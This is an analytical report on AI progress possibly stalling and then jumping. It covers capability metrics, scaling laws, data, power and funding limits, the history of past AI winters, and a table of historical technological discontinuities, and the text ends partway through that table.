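# Strategy and governance for a plateau in AI progress followed by sudden breakthroughs

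## What a plateau, a jump and a false plateau are

A plateau in AI progress is a period in which measured AI capability rises much more slowly than before. A jump, or discontinuity, is an advance well above what the earlier trend predicted. Policy debates often consider them together because a plateau may end in a jump, and because companies, lenders and governments make long commitments based on how fast they assume AI will improve. As of December 2026 there is no plateau. The best AI systems are improving quickly, and a long stall followed by a breakthrough is a scenario to prepare for. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, treats a slowdown or plateau by 2030 as plausible, alongside continued progress at the present rate and a dramatic acceleration.

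In August 2024, the policy analyst Anton Leicht gave an early statement of the problem in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*. Leicht argued that a lull would make politicians complacent and discredit the people who had warned of rapid change, while chips kept getting cheaper, energy supply expanded and the number of users grew. A new method could then exploit this overhang all at once, when governments were least ready for it.

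### Capability, money and results

When people say AI is "stalling" or "booming", they may mean any of three things. The first is capability, or what frontier models (the most capable of their day) can do on tests. The second is the money spent on chips, data centres and researchers. The third is what AI produces, meaning useful work, revenue and, less tangibly, public excitement.

Any of these curves can go flat or fall while another climbs. Capability barely rose for most of a year after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, combines many tests into one score. GPT-4 scores 126.2, and the next model to set a record, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus of February 2024, scores 126.5. The uncertainty around GPT-4's score is wide, from about 121 to 130, so the flat year may partly reflect measurement error. Over roughly the same period, investment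 grew rapidly. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, puts funding for generative AI at €22.2 billion in 2023, eight times the figure for 2022.

In November 2026 the opposite mismatch occurred. Stocks in the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 index lost about $1.8 trillion, according to *Nasdaq selloff signals a costlier, slower AI buildout* (Linford, 2026), and within days Anthropic released a model with a record capability score. *Anthropic's Nasdaq debut opens its books to public scrutiny* (Linford, 2026) reports that the company's own shares closed their first trading day, two weeks after the sell-off, 17% above the offer price. Share prices are an imperfect guide to the money curve, since a firm can keep building data centres while its stock falls.

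Results can lag behind both capability and adoption. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability ranking, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Adoption is also hard to measure. CFG cites official statistics showing that 8% of EU enterprises used AI in 2023, and a private survey in which 33% of EU businesses had adopted it that year.

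In this report, a plateau is a stall in AI capability itself. A false plateau is a period in which people believe progress has stalled although measurements show that it has not. An investment slump is a sharp fall in the money flowing into AI, whether or not capability has stalled. A false plateau may scare investors and cause a slump, and a slump may cut research funding enough to cause a true plateau. Still, a bad week on the stock market is poor evidence of what the next model will be able to do.

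### Shapes the capability curve could take

The simplest shape is steady exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor every year and forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. AI's inputs have grown roughly this way. CFG estimated that effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, was growing 12- to 15-fold a year.

A single S-curve looks nearly the same as an exponential for much of its first half, then flattens as a method approaches its limit. A good exponential fit to past data is therefore weak evidence that no ceiling is near.

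With stacked S-curves, one method flattens as the next takes off, and total progress can look smooth for decades. But if the next method arrives late, progress plateaus and then jumps, and the jump will be larger if chips and users have accumulated in the meantime.

Under acceleration, the yearly rate rises, for instance because AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. The extreme case is hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. No real quantity can do that, so a hyperbola fitted to real data must stop matching it before that date.

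Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight candidate curves to four measures of AI capability and ranked them by how well they predicted later results left out of the fit. On three measures, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. The reasoning line started higher, which amounts to a one-off jump, and climbed two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the growth rate remains uncertain. The fourth measure was based on WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts at working code and no outside tools. On this measure a single straight line predicted best, with no acceleration, but there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

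This comparison was about how strongly progress had sped up, and it was poorly suited to finding a plateau. Only the two candidates with a break allow growth to slow later, because the other six are straight or bend upwards. Epoch AI's earlier method for spotting accelerations had a related limit. It assumed a single breakpoint, but real accelerations may build up continuously, as Epoch AI acknowledges in its summary of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

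### Measuring a jump

To say how large a jump is, one needs a scale that outlasts individual tests, because models soon score close to 100% on any given test and it stops telling them apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is an attempt at such a scale. The paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes a way of stitching tests together. If some models have taken both an old, easy test and a new, hard one, their results link the two, and a model from 2023 becomes comparable with one from 2026 even if the pair have no test in common. The core is one equation:

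expected score = σ( α × (C − D) )

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply the test separates weaker from stronger models. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. Software searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores together. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, gets 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, gets 150. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that a single value means nothing by itself, but differences are meant to be comparable, so a rise from 140 to 150 should be as impressive as one from 100 to 110.

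The size of a jump, in years of progress, is then

(observed value − value the old trend predicted for that date) ÷ old yearly rate

Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. The previous best was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. The 5-point gain is equivalent to a little over four months of progress at that rate.

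That figure doesn't account for the progress the trend already predicted. Epoch AI's trend line is at about 167.9 on 9 November, so the formula gives (174 − 167.9) ÷ 14 ≈ 0.44 years, a little over five months. This is larger than the raw step because GPT-6 Astra was already ahead of the line, which does not reach 169 until December.

An advance worth five months is barely a jump, if it is one at all. Epoch AI's 90% range for a new record-holder on that date runs from about 164 to 174, and Fable 5.2 is at the very top of it. The scores also change, because Epoch AI recalculates all of them whenever it adds models or tests, and it fitted the trend line to data from 1 September, before either of these models was on the index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, an earlier Epoch AI analysis, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, while the November newsletter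 gives it 169. That difference is half of the gap calculated with the formula, so a revision of that size might erase an advance worth five months, though not one worth several years.

The size of a jump also depends on which trend is used as the "old trend". OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released in December 2024, scored 142.7. The line through the non-reasoning models, which rises by about 6 points a year, gives 134.3 for that date, so o1 was about 1.4 years ahead. Measured against the steeper line for reasoning models, it was about six weeks ahead. Both calculations are correct, but an observer in December 2024 could not have drawn the steeper line, because it is based on o1 and later models. Once an analyst fits a new trend through a jump, most of the jump no longer shows up as a departure from the trend. The date of the break is also debatable. In an earlier fit, Epoch AI put it at April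 2024, with scores rising by about 8 points a year before and 15 after.

### How the choice of metric creates or hides a jump

Suppose a model's capability rises one unit at a time, from four units below a test's difficulty to four units above it. The logistic equation, with α set to 1, gives scores of 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. Anyone who saw only that test would report a plateau, then a jump, then another plateau, even though capability rose at a constant pace.

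Something close to this happened in mathematics. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, and its successor Claude Fable 5 scored 88%. On the ECI, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026 against a predicted 162.0, about two weeks ahead of trend. The jump on FrontierMath was real, because problems out of reach a few months earlier had become routine, but it was no sign that AI in general had departed from its trend.

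Progress also differs by subject. GPT-6 Astra took the overall lead with a score of 166, and Lee gave it a record 170 on the mathematics tests. On software engineering it scored 164, below an older Anthropic model's 167, so an analyst who followed only software would have seen no advance at the frontier that day.

Even a measure with no ceiling can mislead if steady progress appears on it as a curve. Suppose a quantity doubles every year: 1, 2, 4, 8. A straight line through the last two points predicts 12 for the following year, but the actual value is 16. The extra 4 equals a year of progress at the old rate, so the formula gives a jump of one year even though the quantity has only kept doubling. Taking logarithms first removes the jump. The time horizon, another widely used measure, behaves this way. It comes from the evaluation group METR and is the length of task, in human working time,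 that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. When the ECI was launched, Epoch AI found that 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, a steady 14 points a year corresponds to a sevenfold yearly increase in task length, so the same progress looks steady on a chart of the ECI and explosive on a chart of the time horizon.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* takes this criticism furthest. It argues that nobody has an interval scale for AI capability, on which each extra unit would mean the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature. If task length were such a scale, the essay points out, the improvement from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all progress up to Opus 4.5. The ECI's equal steps come from the logistic function, which its makers chose by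 convention, and other functions fit the scores about as well. According to the essay, that matters little for the broad picture. Its more serious criticism is that people write new tests to separate current models, so tests and models evolve together. A series of finely graded new tests could make a stall look like steady progress, and the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and time horizons might come from a single flaw that affects both measures.

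The objection seriously weakens claims about curvature and exact sizes, including "five months ahead", but it weakens claims about order much less. Claude Fable 5.2 is more capable than the models of a year earlier, however the scale is spaced. It is therefore sensible to check whether measures built in different ways agree on a supposed jump or plateau, and to treat one that gives a different result, such as WeirdML, as information about where progress is and is not happening.

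### The curve in December 2026

AI capability is rising at least as fast as the steep trend it has followed since 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied for the lead on the ECI, and in the first week of December the top score was still about 5 points above the trend line.

If AI progress stopped today, the index would be slow to show it. If no model ever scored above 174, Epoch AI's trend line, extended at its present slope, would reach that score in about April 2027, and 174 would not fall below the 90% range until around August. Anyone who announced a plateau before then would be relying on evidence other than the index. People announced one in August 2025, when the belief that AI had stalled took hold around the release of GPT-5. GPT-5's score is 150.0, almost exactly the 150.1 that Epoch AI's later trend line predicts for that week.

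## Why AI progress could stall

AI has improved quickly because companies have kept multiplying its inputs. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) splits this growth into three trends. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. Together they raise effective compute about 11-fold a year. Progress could stall if one of these trends ended, if developers ran short of data, or if the method itself reached a limit. Bengio and colleagues mention data and energy as possible causes of a plateau by 2030, and the OECD includes a slowdown among its four scenarios for that year.

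### Diminishing returns to scale

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Post-training then makes the model useful, increasingly through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct answers.

The usual measure of pretraining is the loss, also called log-perplexity. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, one takes the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative logarithm, and averages the results. A model that always gives the right token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. The scaling law links loss to compute:

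loss = irreducible loss + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the compute used in training, and A and α are constants estimated from experiments. The irreducible loss remains because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, called the reducible loss, is proportional to C^(−α).

Suppose the exponent α is 0.05, an illustrative value. Ten times the compute then cuts reducible loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so a millionfold increase would take ten years. These figures depend heavily on α. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses the exponent from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, about 0.15, and finds that halving the loss takes roughly 90 times the compute. At fourfold annual growth, that would take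 a little over three years.

The formula has no point at which progress stops. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss, so each gain is smaller than the last, yet each increase costs about ten times as much as the one before unless computing gets cheaper. A stall of this kind would therefore begin when a company decided not to pay for the next increase. Researchers inside the company would see it first, in a flattening loss curve. The public might notice months later, when an expensive new model seemed little better than the old one.

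Something like this happened at OpenAI. Its base models (models before post-training) barely improved on this measure in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog analysis of figures the company published in November. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model released in February 2025. Many people found it disappointing, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says it reinforced headlines that scaling was dead.

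OpenAI may not have reached diminishing returns. In *gw's Shortform*, the anonymous forum writer gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that it used only a small amount of test data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026, which fits gw's explanation better than diminishing returns. The episode suggests that one company's engineering problems can cause a plateau lasting years.

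### Why a small fall in loss can bring a large gain in ability

OpenAI's models became much more capable during those flat years. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI, and Faisal (2026) reports the figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses of 0.902 to 0.904, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 scored 137, ten points above GPT-4o, although its loss was only about 3% lower, at 0.876. Other changes in training may have contributed to that gain.

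Long tasks help to explain why tiny improvements matter. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is

steps ≈ ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task without error. At 99.5% accuracy per step, the same chance extends to 138 steps, and at 99.9% to 693. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, used this arithmetic in 2023 to argue that language models would fail at long tasks because small errors compound. But *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues from the same arithmetic that when accuracy is already high, a gain too small to notice on a short test can multiply the length of task a model can finish.

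The researchers tested this on a deliberately tedious task. They gave each model a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn while the model kept a running total. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models lasted longer, with no sign that the benefit of size was shrinking. The formula assumes that errors are independent, but models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Reasoning models largely avoided this effect, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

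In an idealised model that Fogelson and colleagues use, a low error rate is roughly proportional to reducible loss, so doubling the length of tasks an AI can complete requires halving that loss. With the Chinchilla exponent and effective compute growing 11-fold a year, this takes nearly two years. METR had measured a doubling about every seven months, so most of the growth must have come from something other than the pretraining scaling law. Even the two-year doubling continues only as long as effective compute keeps multiplying.

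A 2025 forum discussion, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, contains a good argument that reinforcement learning can't sustain the pace of AI progress for long. Companies at first spent little compute on reinforcement learning, so they could scale it up very quickly. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, it can grow only as fast as total compute, and the speedup will have been a one-off that moved the trend forward by less than a year. A related worry is that models score higher by "thinking" for longer, which makes each answer more expensive. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* rejects that explanation, and a reader's comment there suggests checking whether the cost of running models doubles faster than the length of task they can do.

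Capability was still rising steeply in November 2026, which counts against an early end to the spurt. However, pretraining began to improve again that year, which could have hidden a slowdown in reinforcement learning. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a more direct estimate, using models that anyone can download. Among models with equal pretraining loss, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-model frontier (range 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a complete halt in pretraining gains would roughly halve the pace of progress.

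### Shortage of training data

In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that developers would start using the entire stock of public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. According to the Chinchilla study, training text should grow with the square root of compute, so when compute grows fourfold each year, developers need twice as much text each year. At that rate, even doubling the world's supply of text would meet their needs for only one more year.

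Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past this fairly smoothly by training models on data they generate themselves by practicing in simulations and in the real world. Reinforcement learning already works this way for tasks where a computer can check the answer. But people have to build those tasks, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* points out that scaling up post-training takes a lot of high-quality data, which is slow to design and collect.

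A data shortage would therefore probably appear first as uneven progress. Scores in mathematics and programming would keep rising while those in fields without quick, reliable checks levelled off. Results on WeirdML, the coding test on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, may be a sign of this. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on the test's unusual conditions. A gap caused by missing training exercises might last months or a couple of years. It could last much longer in work such as long-term business strategy, where the right answer takes years to emerge. The recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss suggests that data has not yet run out, though OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, a narrow sample of human writing.

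### Limits on power and chips

Electricity is the limit with the clearest evidence. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports that demand from data centres is growing 19% a year and the grid 2%. In the United States, getting from an application for a grid connection to commercial operation typically takes about five years, according to Goldman Sachs figures in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026). Developers cancelled or significantly delayed 86 projects between January and October 2026, and local opposition contributed to 76 of them.

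Sources disagree about how soon a lack of electricity could stop AI progress. Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, cites a projection that American AI data centres will grow from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 by 2030. Another tenfold rise by 2035 would require more electricity each year than the whole country now buys. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, argues that America has enough electricity for its data centres but struggles to get it to the right places. They can both be right, because Gillett is describing 2026 and Horton's total becomes impossible to supply only in the 2030s. Technology companies are building their own gas plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

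Chips also face delays. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov expects most of the large Nvidia systems announced for 2027 to be in place only in 2029.

The first signs of a physical limit would be construction delays, higher computing prices and tighter caps on customers' use. Capability scores would show the effect later, because developers could temporarily move chips from serving customers to research. The shortage might last two to five years and ease gradually as new sites opened. It does not appear to be holding back the best models yet. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, far below outside estimates. Better algorithms had compensated for the smaller amount of computing.

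### A skill the method cannot learn

More chips would not help if the method itself could not learn something essential. One precedent is the perceptron, an early neural network with a single layer of adjustable connections, for which researchers had high hopes in the 1960s. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical analysis of what it could not do. For example, it cannot learn to answer "yes" only when exactly one of two inputs is on, because it can only separate cases with a straight line, and no straight line separates the two "yes" cases from the two "no" cases. Extra layers solve the problem, but a practical way to train them did not become widely known until 1986.

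With a limit like this, scores on one kind of task would stay flat while models grew and improved at everything else. Bengio and colleagues list some candidates from early 2026: reasoning about physical space, counting objects in an image, and recovering from basic errors in long pieces of work. None of these is backed by a proof like Minsky and Papert's, and apparent limits on language models have often disappeared. In 2025 Shojaee and colleagues argued that reasoning models give only an "illusion of thinking", because they fail when a puzzle gets longer. Sinha and colleagues replied that such models have the right plan but make mistakes carrying it out. In their own test, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in one turn without writing out its reasoning, while R1, the version trained to reason, completed more than 100.

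That record supports the optimists, but it covers only the failures people have noticed so far. Genewein and colleagues consider it equally possible that AI progress under the present approach will reach its natural limits by the end of the decade. The end of this kind of plateau would be the hardest to predict, because it would depend on somebody having the right idea.

### Lost funding and the AI winters

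Funding for AI research has collapsed twice, in periods known as AI winters. Each time, a method had fallen short of its promoters' promises.

In 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM had a computer translate about 60 Russian sentences, and predicted that machine translation would be solved within three to five years. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. Programs of the time did well on small, tidy problems but failed on realistic ones, which had too many possibilities to search. In 1966 an American expert committee found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and most government funding for it ended. A critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973 led Britain to end support for AI at all but a few universities. The US defence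 research agency, DARPA, under pressure from Congress to fund work with direct military uses, had also cut its AI grants heavily by 1974.

Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that stored specialists' knowledge as thousands of hand-written if-then rules. In 1982 Japan launched its Fifth Generation project to build machines that could reason and hold conversations. Some expert systems saved companies money, but the rules were costly to maintain and failed in situations their authors had not foreseen. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations could do the same work for less. DARPA cut its AI funding again, and the Japanese project ended in 1992 well short of its goals.

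The cuts probably made the first stall longer. In his 1974 doctoral thesis, Paul Werbos described a way to train networks with several layers, which remedied the perceptron's weakness. Few researchers were still working on neural networks, and the idea took another 12 years to catch on. Slow computers also contributed to the delay, so it is hard to say how much of it came from lack of funding. Still, fewer people and experiments produced fewer results, which gave funders less reason to come back. Britain resumed large-scale support only in 1983, a decade after Lighthill's report.

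Today's industry is less vulnerable to a single unfavourable report. Private companies pay for most of the work, and at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues. The work is also far more expensive. Horton cites an estimate of $800 billion a year for building data centres. If that spending grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about $12.5 trillion a year in three years, roughly a tenth of the world economy. Goldman Sachs expects a total of $7.6 trillion between 2026 and 2031, according to Mills. So even a forecast without a slump implies that spending will soon grow much more slowly than it has.

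If spending stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would still raise effective compute by 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 times a year, instead of about 11. Capability on the ECI rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so the yearly gain would fall from 14 points to about 9. If, as in the AI winters, smaller research budgets also slowed algorithmic progress, cutting its yearly gain from threefold to twofold, effective compute would only triple each year. The ECI would then rise by about 6 points a year, close to its pace before reasoning models. These figures are rough, but they suggest that frozen budgets alone would cause a marked slowdown, and that a true plateau would require deep cuts or a second cause.

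If funding fell, the first signs would be cancelled chip orders and departing researchers. Models would probably keep improving for some months, because companies could still use the chips they had bought and finish the experiments they had begun. A funding drought as long as Britain's in the 1970s seems unlikely because AI now has so many paying users. But frontier research is harder to sustain on a small budget than it was then. Paul Werbos could work out backpropagation as a doctoral student, whereas testing a new idea on a frontier model now takes a data centre.

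## Why a plateau could end in a jump

A plateau could end in a jump, with several years' worth of improvement arriving within months, or progress could pick up a little each year. A jump could happen if a new method replaced an exhausted one, if a skill improved enough to make many tasks possible at once, or if AI systems sped up the search for better methods.

A plateau would make any later jump look bigger, because analysts measure jumps in years of progress at the previous rate, and that rate would be lower. At the pace of 2026, 14 extra points on the Epoch Capabilities Index equal one year of progress. After a plateau in which the index rose by 2 points a year, the same 14 points would equal seven years. The gain in capability is identical, but people who had planned around the slow rate would have more to revise.

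### A new method replaces an exhausted one

Researchers have good reasons to stay with an established method while it still works. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, lists several. Companies have built data centres and hired specialists for the current approach, it brings returns sooner than basic research, and a switch could leave them with equipment they can't use. But the rising cost of each new model gives them a reason to look for something cheaper.

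A plateau shifts this balance because the old method no longer brings enough improvement. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect radical changes of method to come in response to reaching a limit. Somebody finds an approach with higher limits, and others copy it. They can scale it up quickly if it suits existing chips, data and engineers.

Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, improved slowly for decades and then jumped. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), the first one, discovered in 1911, worked only below 4.2 kelvin (about −269°C). The record temperature then rose by less than half a degree a year. Physicists took a Nobel-winning theory from 1957 to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, which led others to test similar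 materials. One of these worked at over 90 kelvin in 1987, and the record reached about 125 kelvin by 1988.

A new method can also take over without a jump. If it starts out worse and improves in public, everyone can watch it catch up, and the best result so far starts rising faster once the new method moves ahead. Reasoning models came closer to a jump in 2024, when the first one was about 1.4 years ahead of the older trend.

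A plateau may persist because nobody has the right idea, or because a good idea needs data that doesn't exist. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of publicly known training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data cut the computing needed for a given result 12-fold, while better recipes cut it only 3.7-fold, or about 1.24-fold a year. A clever algorithm without suitable data might therefore disappoint. But these results are weak evidence about what an entirely new approach could do, because the recipes were refinements of one approach and the experiments used at most 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the 10^26 that marks a very large training run.

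### A skill crosses a threshold

In 1919 the record speed for crossing the Atlantic roughly quadrupled. Ships had held the record until then because aeroplanes, though faster every year, could not fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping. Once they could, all the speed they had gained since 1903 showed up in the record at once. Grace points out that if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could have made the crossing at its top speed of 30 miles an hour, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

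A plateau can also end in a jump when a job needs several skills and an AI does it only as well as its weakest skill allows. Suppose coding and planning rise from 50 to 90 on some scale while the ability to recover from mistakes stays at 20. The AI's usefulness also stays at 20, which looks like a plateau. If better training then lifts recovery to 85, usefulness jumps from 20 to 85. Without the earlier gains in coding and planning, it would have reached only 50. In this model, one weak skill accounts for both the plateau and the jump, and the longer it stays weak, the more the other skills can improve.

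The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described a mild case in January 2026. He felt that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both released late in 2025, were only incrementally better than their predecessors but had crossed an "invisible capability line" beyond which they could handle much harder coding problems. On the general index, Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 Pro a score of 155.1, close to the roughly 154.9 that the trend of 14 points a year implies for its release date.

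Thresholds often produce no jump. After one weak skill improves, another may become the bottleneck. If people supply the missing skill themselves, they start using the AI early and its benefits arrive gradually. Different jobs also have different thresholds, so their jumps can add up to a smooth total.

Some threshold jumps are predictable. An intercontinental missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The fastest aircraft that had carried a military load across by 1945 flew at 288 knots, so the first missile to cross was bound to break the record by a wide margin. Grace argues that anyone following rocket speeds could have predicted this. AI evaluators might get similar warning by measuring component skills separately.

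### AI speeds up the search for better methods

If AI systems can write code, run experiments and suggest ideas, they help to produce better AI systems, which help more in turn. Shah and colleagues use a model from growth economics to show when this research feedback would run away:

yearly growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on the ratio r = λ/β, where λ is how much extra research effort helps and β is how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Research effort then rises in proportion to A, the efficiency of AI software, so the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress keeps speeding up if r is above 1. It slows if r is below 1, because ideas get harder to find faster than the AI researchers improve.

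If β is 1, a value chosen for illustration, each doubling of efficiency takes about an eighth longer than the one before when r = 0.83, and 13% less time when r = 1.2. In the second case, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight times the length of the first doubling. Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated r at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value might exceed 1. For computer vision and several other fields, the median estimate was above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin.

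The model assumes that research requires only thinking. In practice researchers also need chips for experiments, and some ideas can be tested only in a large and expensive training run, so the model overstates the speed of the feedback. On the other hand, it leaves out growth in the number of chips.

A plateau would weaken the feedback from using AI to do AI research, because models that had stopped improving would also stop improving as researchers. Companies could still run more copies of them for longer, but this could end the plateau only if the models were already good enough to find something new. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that it is conceivable that AI could contribute to a burst of advances in the algorithms used to train AI as early as 2027.

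Evidence from the companies is mixed. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that, by Google DeepMind's own account, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

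The two statements can both be true. If ideas get harder to find, a laboratory needs more and more research effort to keep its pace, and AI may have been supplying the additional effort. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking in an interview about a company with products to sell, so the October figures deserve more weight.

At Anthropic, contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Kwa (2026), in METR's *Notes*, argues that under standard economic assumptions this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. But more code does not guarantee proportionally faster discoveries, especially if experiments have to wait for chips.

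In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's capability trend became about twice as steep in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people credit coding agents for the second change, but nobody credits them for the first, when agents were still poor. The writer suggests that Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. If so, the same new method caused both accelerations, and the second is not evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

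Outsiders can't settle this with public data. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains and possible discontinuities is how much AI speeds up AI research. AI companies are best placed to measure this, but each has a competitive reason not to share the results.

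### How often other technologies have jumped

Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts looked for jumps in the history of technology, hoping to learn how likely one is in AI. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) describes how the researchers collected candidates, such as the cotton gin, from their own knowledge, online searches and public suggestions, for which they offered a bounty. For each one, they chose related measures, found historical data, and extended the earlier trend to see how many years early the advance had come. For example, if a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, a leap to 800 would be 100 years of progress in five years, or a discontinuity of 95 years.

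Researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and found 88 discontinuities, each amounting to at least ten years of progress at once. Many occurred in trends so noisy or patchy that a large departure meant little. Ten events each produced more than a century of progress at once and, in the researchers' judgement, clearly broke with the earlier trend.

| Event | Record | Years of earlier progress |
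|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
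| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
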